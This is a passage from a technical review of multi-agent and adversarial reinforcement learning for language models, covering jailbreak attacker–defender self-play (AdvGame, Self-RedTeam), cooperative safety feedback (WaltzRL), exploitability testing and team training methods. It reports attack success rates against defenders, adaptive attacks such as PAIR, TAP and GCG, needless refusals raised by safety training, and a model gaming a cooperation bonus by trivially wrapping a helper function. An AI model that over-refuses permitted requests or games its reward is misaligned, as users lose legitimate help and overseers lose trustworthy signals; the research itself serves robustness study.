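| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 61.3 |
| AdvGame, attacker trained only on format | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 | 61.8 |
| AdvGame, each output scored alone | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 | 56.3 |
| AdvGame, no moving average | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 | 60.6 |
| AdvGame with GRPO | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 | 51.5 |

Training the attacker helped, especially on WildJailbreak, but judging outputs in pairs and generating the training text from moving averages of both models' weights mattered more. Without the moving averages, AdvGame did worse than Self-RedTeam on both HarmBench and WildJailbreak, even though it still had separate models and the swapped goals.

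The variant in the last row is the closest match to Self-RedTeam. It replaces the preference-based training with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, but keeps the separate models and swapped goals. It outperforms Self-RedTeam on all three attack benchmarks, but only slightly on HarmBench. Most of AdvGame's advantage on HarmBench therefore came from something other than dropping the zero-sum assumption.

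Paulus and colleagues describe the learning curves as unstable for the GRPO run and stable for the preference-based runs. Adding the moving averages to the GRPO version raised HarmBench attack success from 14.9% to 33.6%, so they do not always fix this instability.

AdvGame also increased over-refusal. The Qwen model answered 94.4% of WildJailbreak's benign prompts after training, down from 100%. Llama-3.1-8B answered 69.9%, down from 98.8%, although Self-RedTeam had a similar effect on that model.

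### WaltzRL and a cooperative partner

*The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the opponent with a partner. In its method, WaltzRL, a conversation agent drafts a reply and a feedback agent can suggest a revision. The conversation agent earns 1 for a reply that is safe and doesn't refuse needlessly, and 0 otherwise. Most of the feedback agent's reward is the revised reply's score minus the draft's. For a given draft, both agents therefore benefit from a better revision.

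The feedback agent's reward still changes as the drafts improve. If 40% of drafts are already good and feedback repairs 80% of the rest, the average improvement is 0.48. Once 90% of drafts are good, the same repair rate gives only 0.08. The feedback agent also has fewer bad drafts to learn from. Zhang and colleagues therefore train it first against a frozen conversation agent, so that it learns to recognise problems while they are still common. They then train both agents together.

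With Llama-3.1-8B, joint training reduced average attack success over three benchmarks from 26.5% to 3.7%, and needless refusals from 25.7% to 7.6%. Training only the conversation agent gave 12.2% attack success and 8.6% needless refusals. Training only the feedback agent gave 5.1% and 14.2%, so the main benefit of joint training over this was fewer refusals. The finished system includes both agents, unlike Self-RedTeam's, but the feedback agent intervened on only 6.7% of general requests.

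WaltzRL takes its attack prompts from a fixed dataset instead of training an attacker, so it avoids the problem of an attacker and defender continually adapting to each other. But because the prompts are fixed, even if its two agents reached an equilibrium, that would not show whether the finished system can resist attacks designed for it.

### A cycle behind steady progress

The usual training curves don't show whether a policy is improving or circling. Suppose developers save three checkpoints of a policy that plays against itself. The table gives the percentage of games that each row's checkpoint wins against each column's.

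| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1 | 50 | 30 | 70 | 50 |
| Checkpoint 2 | 70 | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| Checkpoint 3 | 30 | 70 | 50 | 50 |

Each checkpoint beats the one before it 70% of the time. If strength were a single number, as in chess ratings, checkpoint 3 would beat checkpoint 1 about 84% of the time, but it wins only 30% of the time. The average win rate stays at 50%, and so does the self-play win rate, because each policy ties with itself. Tracking only these two figures would miss that the latest policy loses to the checkpoint from two rounds earlier 70% of the time.

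Success rates can hide a cycle between an attacker and a defender in the same way. Suppose there are three tactics, and the defender blocks only the one it trained against most recently. That tactic succeeds 10% of the time and the others 60%. The success rate is then 60% after each attacker update and 10% after each defender update. These rates would be the same if both sides were steadily improving and each update offset the other side's last gain. Developers can distinguish the two cases by testing every saved attacker against every saved defender. Late defenders will resist early attackers if the defender is making lasting progress, but in a cycle some early attackers will still beat them.

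*Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) describes a setup that needs this check. It alternates updates between two separate models with opposed rewards, and compares their dynamics to those of generative adversarial networks for images, the systems whose instability the game $xy$ was meant to explain.

*FORK* (2026) reports the full set of matches between an attacker and a guardrail that take turns updating, four times each. Averaged over all the attackers, the attack success rate fell from 51.0% against the original guardrail to 36.5% after its first update and 32.7% after its second. But the second attacker succeeded most often against the third updated guardrail, rather than the third or fourth attacker. This could be a sign of forgetting, which can lead to a cycle, or it could be noise, since the test had only 65 cases and each one changes a success rate by about 1.5 points.

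A training curve is weaker evidence than a set of matches. *GPT-Red* plots the attacker's success rate against one of the defenders over a large training run at OpenAI. It describes the dynamics as healthy, with attackers changing their strategies as the defenders improve. But attackers would also keep changing their strategies if the two sides were going in a cycle, so the curve can't rule that out.

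An attacker's success rate can also mislead if the scoring ignores the quality of its attacks. In *CHASE* (2026), the attacker's raw success rate rose over three rounds of joint training, from 0.51 to 0.62 and then 0.76, but the average convincingness of its successful attacks fell from 4.79 out of 5 to 2.38.

Liu and colleagues report no matches between checkpoints, and neither do Paulus and colleagues.

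### Training a fresh opponent

Matches between checkpoints can reveal only weaknesses that some saved opponent already exploits. Exploitability is a stronger test. To measure it for a defender $\pi_D$, let $S(\pi_A, \pi_D)$ be the success rate of attacker $\pi_A$. The most that a new attacker could gain is

$$\max_{\pi_A'} S(\pi_A', \pi_D) \;-\; S(\pi_A, \pi_D).$$

In a game scored by success rate, an equilibrium is a point where training a new attacker against the frozen defender gains nothing, and neither does training a new defender against the frozen attacker. If the players' objectives also include a KL penalty or bonuses, each gain should be calculated using that player's full objective.

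Finding the exact maximum is impossible in a large game. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) instead uses search and reinforcement learning to train an opponent against a fixed policy. This method learned to exploit an agent based on AlphaZero, a system known for superhuman play at chess and Go. The result is a lower bound on exploitability, because an opponent that wins has found a weakness but a poorly trained one may miss weaknesses that exist. *ApproxED* (2023) trains policies to reduce an estimate of their own exploitability.

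*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) used such opponents to track a self-play run, training a new one against each of several frozen checkpoints of an agent that plays Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. The opponents' winnings shrank as the agent gained experience, to about 0.25 units per round in a three-player version. The agent was therefore becoming harder to exploit, but an opponent trained to beat it could still win.

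*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tests six recent models in a very small game, a version of matching pennies with unequal prizes. The opponent is a simple rule fitted to the model's past choices. For each prompt, half of the model's replies determine the opponent's best action, and the other half are used to measure how well that action does. The opponent earned between 16% and 56% more than its equilibrium payoff. When the models had access to a randomising tool, this ranged from about −2% to 14%. An attacker at equilibrium may need to mix its tactics in exact proportions, and these results suggest that language models do this poorly without such a tool.

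None of the three main studies trained a fresh attacker against its finished defender. Paulus and colleagues provide a partial substitute by using adaptive attacks, which search for weaknesses in a fixed model. Against AdvGame's Qwen defender, the attacker from the same run succeeded on 11.3% of requests, with ten attempts per request. PAIR and TAP, two methods that write readable prompts, succeeded on 7.2% and 10.0%. Against the Llama defender, the jointly trained attacker succeeded on 9.7%, PAIR on 9.1% and TAP on 12.8%. The jointly trained attacker was therefore about as strong as PAIR and TAP. This would be expected near an equilibrium, but also if all three methods miss the same weaknesses.

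GCG, which can produce unreadable strings, succeeded on about 25% of requests against both defenders. Paulus and colleagues deliberately restrict their game to readable text, so an equilibrium of the game would not guarantee robustness to attacks like GCG, though GCG's success is not evidence against convergence within the game.

A direct test would be practical at this scale, since Liu and colleagues' training runs took about two to four hours on four GPUs. They had already trained an attacker against a fixed defender to compare tactics. Repeating that run against the Self-RedTeam defender at several checkpoints, including the final one, and from several random starts would give a lower bound on its exploitability over time. If fresh attackers gained little at late checkpoints, that would be much stronger evidence of convergence than a flat win rate. If their gains rose and fell as training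 continued, the run would probably be circling rather than converging.

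## Why can team-mates with a shared reward still destabilise each other?

A shared reward makes the team a potential game, but it does not coordinate the members' updates. In the earlier file-format example, where one team-mate starts with JSON and the other with XML, each correctly calculates that switching alone would raise the reward from 0 to 1. If both switch at once, their formats still differ and the reward stays at 0.

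Taking turns solves this only if the second team-mate responds to what the first one does now. If it relies instead on samples from the previous round, when the formats still differed, it predicts a gain of 1 from switching. It then switches, and the formats differ again. Sequential updates based on old samples can therefore have the same effect as simultaneous ones.

Language models rarely switch this abruptly. Let $p$ and $q$ be the two models' probabilities of writing JSON. The expected reward is $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$, and a simultaneous gradient step of size $\eta$ multiplies the disagreement, $p - q$, by $1 - 2\eta$ and the shared leaning towards one format, $p + q - 1$, by $1 + 2\eta$. Small steps therefore lead to agreement unless $p + q$ is exactly 1, and only steps of 1 or more can keep the models swapping formats. The models are more likely to get stuck. If one always writes JSON and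 the other always writes XML, every sample earns 0, so an update that compares samples with their average has nothing to reinforce.

Updating the models in turn can also leave the team stuck on JSON when matching on XML would earn twice the reward, because switching one model alone raises the reward only if its partner already writes XML more than a third of the time. Limiting the size of each update makes the move to XML even harder. In this case, the team needs to change both models at once.

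### How samples go stale

The TeamTR method of Xie and colleagues addresses stale samples in teams of agents that write to a shared text. Training runs in stages, and each stage updates every agent once. Collecting conversations at the start of a stage and reusing them for all the updates saves compute, but by the time the fifth agent trains, four others have changed, so it learns from conversations that the team would no longer have. TeamTR collects new conversations before every update. It also keeps the KL divergence between an agent's old and new policies, averaged over the texts that the team produces, below a limit $\delta$.

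To bound the harm from outdated conversations, they start with Pinsker's inequality, which turns the KL limit into a limit proportional to $\sqrt{\delta}$ on how much the agent's output probabilities change. A changed message affects everything that the team writes after it, so the distribution of texts can shift by more than the agent's own policy did. The estimated gain from an update is an average of advantages over those texts. If no advantage exceeds $A_{\max}$ in size and $\gamma$ is the discount factor for later rewards, one agent's change can distort the estimate by at most

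$$c\sqrt{\delta}, \qquad c = \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma\,A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Call this amount one unit. With fresh samples, each update costs one unit, because the agent's own change makes its samples slightly out of date. With stale samples, an agent also pays one unit for every team-mate that changed before it. The total penalties for $n$ agents with equal limits are

$$\text{fresh: } n, \qquad\qquad \text{stale: } 1 + 2 + \dots + n = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}.$$

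The total for five agents is therefore 5 units with fresh samples and 15 with stale ones, and for eight agents it is 8 and 36. If the agents' limits differ, the first agent's $\sqrt{\delta}$ counts $n$ times in the stale total and the last agent's only once. Developers who must reuse samples can therefore reduce the total by leaving the largest changes until last.

Reweighting the old conversations, as in the reward-model method described earlier, is a poor substitute for collecting new ones. In a team of five Qwen3-8B agents, the weights became so uneven that a batch of 1,000 conversations was equivalent to about 410 equally weighted ones at the second agent's update and about 40 at the fifth's.

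### What the guarantees cover

*SAT* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents Sequential Agent Tuning, a method closely related to TeamTR and from the same lead author. Both methods update agents one at a time on fresh samples, and both have a penalty that grows in proportion to $n$. SAT's theory allows several agents to act at once, whereas TeamTR's assumes that one speaks at a time. But SAT's theory requires the KL limit to hold for every possible text. Developers can't check that from samples, though they can estimate the average KL that TeamTR limits.

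| Guarantee | Quantity it concerns | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Exact improvements, one agent at a time, in a finite game | The true team reward | It rises with every change |
| The main theorems of TeamTR and SAT | The true return | It changes by at least the estimated gain minus the penalties, which can be a negative number |
| SAT's ascent theorem | The estimated gain that training maximises | It does not fall during a stage if the steps are small enough |
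| TeamTR's result on upgraded agents | The lower bound on the true return | It does not fall if the new agent achieves a higher estimated gain under the same KL limit |

Neither paper's theorems guarantee improvement, although both papers describe their main results in terms of it. The SAT paper proves that one update can raise the true return by at most $A_{\max}\sqrt{2\delta}/(1-\gamma)$. The penalty is $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times this maximum, so it is at least as large as the greatest possible gain whenever $\gamma$ is one half or more. A discount factor of $\gamma$ corresponds roughly to a conversation of $1/(1-\gamma)$ turns. For three turns, the penalty is twice the greatest possible gain, and for ten turns it is nine times. A smaller $\delta$ doesn't help, because it shrinks both by the same factor.

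The theorems still limit how much harm an update can do and explain why reusing samples should hurt larger teams more. TeamTR also tracks an estimate of its lower bound during training, but describes it as a diagnostic rather than a literal guarantee for each stage.

### Larger teams and stronger team-mates

The TeamTR experiments mostly used three agents from the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, with $\delta = 0.01$. The benchmarks covered mathematics, logic puzzles, planning and tasks where the model must ask for missing information. Xie and colleagues report an average gain of 7.1% over single-agent and sequential baselines. Across the nine scores in their main comparison, TeamTR beat the best multi-agent baseline, a debate with a judge, by an average of 7.0 points. It gained 17 points on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition but less than 2 on a number-guessing game.

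A test with different team sizes is closer to the theory. It used identical Qwen3-1.7B agents on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, and gave both methods the same number of conversations per stage. The gap in the table is the difference between the gains estimated from stale samples and those estimated from fresh samples, summed over the agents.

| Agents | Accuracy, stale samples | Accuracy, TeamTR | Gap, stale samples | Gap, TeamTR |
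|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.1% | 83.5% | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 79.5% | 85.2% | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 71.2% | 86.8% | 0.68 | 0.09 |
| 8 | 58.7% | 87.9% | 1.89 | 0.15 |

With stale samples, each added agent made the team perform worse. The gap grew about 24-fold from two agents to eight, close to the 28-fold growth implied by the theory's worst case.

The researchers take the roughly linear growth in the right-hand column as confirmation of the theory, but the linear penalty concerns a different quantity. Collecting fresh samples avoids relying on the stale estimate but does not stop the two estimates from drifting apart, and the worst-case drift is quadratic under either method. TeamTR's smaller gap probably reflects smaller policy changes, since the baselines exceeded the KL limit more often in a related test. The accuracy difference may therefore reflect both fresh samples and smaller updates.

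Ablations with three Qwen3-8B agents suggest that fresh samples and the KL limit both matter. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems was 88.1% with the full method, 79.3% with new samples only after every second update, and 71.1% with no new samples. With fresh samples but no KL limit, it was 68.3%.

Resampling added less overhead than one might expect. Over 40 stages, TeamTR used 11.1% more tokens than the baseline, and each update took 12% longer. Based on the totals, TeamTR had about 410 conversations per update, while the baseline had about 1,100 per stage and could reuse them for all three agents. Resampling therefore also meant a smaller batch for each update.

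Replacing an agent with a stronger one can also disrupt a team. When the researchers swapped a 1.5-billion-parameter agent for Qwen3-8B halfway through training, accuracy on the AIME problems immediately fell by 18.3 points. Much of the drop came from mismatched conventions, as in the file-format example. Giving all the agents the same system prompt, reasoning tags and tool-call format reduced the drop to 6.2 points. Training the new agent to imitate the old one on 500 sample texts reduced it to 2.9 points, and the team eventually reached 85.3% accuracy, compared with 58.2% when the agent was swapped without preparation.

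The SAT paper claims that agents can be upgraded without retraining the others. Replacing two of its three 4-billion-parameter agents with 8-billion-parameter ones raised a composite score by 10.4%. But its guarantee also requires the new agent to behave much like the old one at the start, so using a better model does not by itself ensure that the guarantee holds.

### Updating everyone at once

Simultaneous updates can work when the samples are fresh. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of models with MAGRPO. Both models answer at the same time, the pair receives one reward, and both updates use the same advantage. This advantage is the pair's return minus the average return for a group of attempts. MAGRPO has no KL penalty, no clipping of large updates and no convergence theorem.

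In the coding task, one Qwen2.5-Coder-3B model wrote a helper function and another wrote the main function, without seeing each other's work. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, training raised the share of tests passed from 42.5% to 61.6%, compared with 65.6% for a single fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model. The score for using the helper properly rose more, from 22.7% to 83.4%, so the pair improved mainly on the part of the reward that rewarded cooperation.

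Training on HumanEval was unstable, which Liu and colleagues attribute to problems that are too simple to divide, such as finding the length of a string. On these, the main function can collect the cooperation bonus just by wrapping the helper function. On a new set of problems suited to two programmers, returns were higher and less variable, and the pair passed 71.2% of tests, compared with 66.7% for the single model. The instability therefore seems to come at least partly from the reward and the choice of problems. Isolating the effect of simultaneous updates would require comparing them with updating the models in turn, on the same problems and with equally fresh samples.

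A shared reward also adds noise, because each agent's score includes results that it did not cause. CORY, a 2024 method by Ma and colleagues, is an early example. One copy of a model, the pioneer, answers a question. Another copy, the observer, sees the question and that answer before writing its own. Both train together on the sum of their scores, and they swap roles periodically so that either can later work alone.

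When the researchers hid the pioneer's answers but kept the summed reward, rewards became unstable and the copies moved further from their starting point. With those answers hidden, neither copy could influence the other's score. If the two scores are independent and equally variable, adding them doubles the variance of the reward without adding information about either copy's own answer.

With the answers visible, CORY was steadier than single-model training with PPO. On film reviews, GPT-2 Large reached a similar reward under CORY with less than half the KL divergence. On school mathematics problems, Llama-2-7B's reward under PPO peaked after about 50 iterations and then declined, while its reward under CORY stayed more stable. These are small, old models, and CORY has no convergence guarantee. Still, the results show that a second learner need not destabilise training if it supplies useful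 information as well as noise.

### Rewards that go stale in storage

Stored rewards, like stored conversations, can go out of date. *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the July 2026 study of shaping bonuses, measured the damage this does in teams of three small networks that learn from up to 5,000 stored episodes. A frozen language model turned written instructions into the weights that determined the bonus, one for each of five features, such as avoiding collisions. In the "changing" condition, the model produced new weights after every episode. In the "smoothed" condition, the weights moved only a fifth of the way to the new values each time.

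| Task | No bonus | Changing bonus | Smoothed bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering landmarks | 74.4% | 15.2% | 86.7% |
| Foraging | 0.1% | 95.0% | 95.9% |
| StarCraft combat | 98.8% | 96.4% | 99.9% |

On the landmark task, all five runs with changing weights collapsed. Holding the weights fixed within long phases of training also prevented collapse, with a success rate of 84.1%. On the foraging task, the agents almost never found the reward unaided, and even an inconsistent bonus was far better than none. The result also depends on the learning algorithm. With a simpler way of combining the agents' value estimates, changing weights lowered success on the landmark task only from 80.0% to 75.2%.

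Stale rewards are one of four explanations the researchers offer, and their experiments do not distinguish between them. The bonus could also have changed too fast for the agents to follow, even with up-to-date stored rewards. A simple test would be to store the five feature values with each step and recompute the bonus from the current weights whenever the learner reuses that step. If the collapse persisted, stale storage would not be the main cause.

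Another result suggests that changing weights may not be the only cause. The researchers took a trained landmark team with an 80% success rate, set the weights to match a new instruction, and held them constant for 5,000 more episodes of training. Success fell to 0.5% or less for all three instructions they tried. Continuing training with the original weights would show whether the new bonus or the resumed training caused the drop.

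### Freezing all agents but one

Developers can keep team-mates from changing by training one agent and freezing the rest. The frozen agents then become part of a fixed environment, so the guarantees of single-agent learning apply again, as far as they hold for large networks. Samples still go out of date, but only because the learner itself changes.

Freezing some agents limits the team to the best response to those agents. If a frozen partner always writes JSON, the learner will match it, and the team will never find the better XML arrangement. In the WaltzRL experiments described earlier, training only the feedback agent gave nearly as much protection against attacks as training both agents, but left almost twice as many needless refusals.

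Freezing can also be temporary, as in WaltzRL's first stage of training. Turn-taking methods freeze everyone but the current learner and then rotate, which lets the whole team adapt but requires fresh samples again. A permanently frozen team avoids that need only until developers replace one of its members. The remaining agents are then still adapted to the old member, and the team may show the same kind of drop as in the TeamTR swap.
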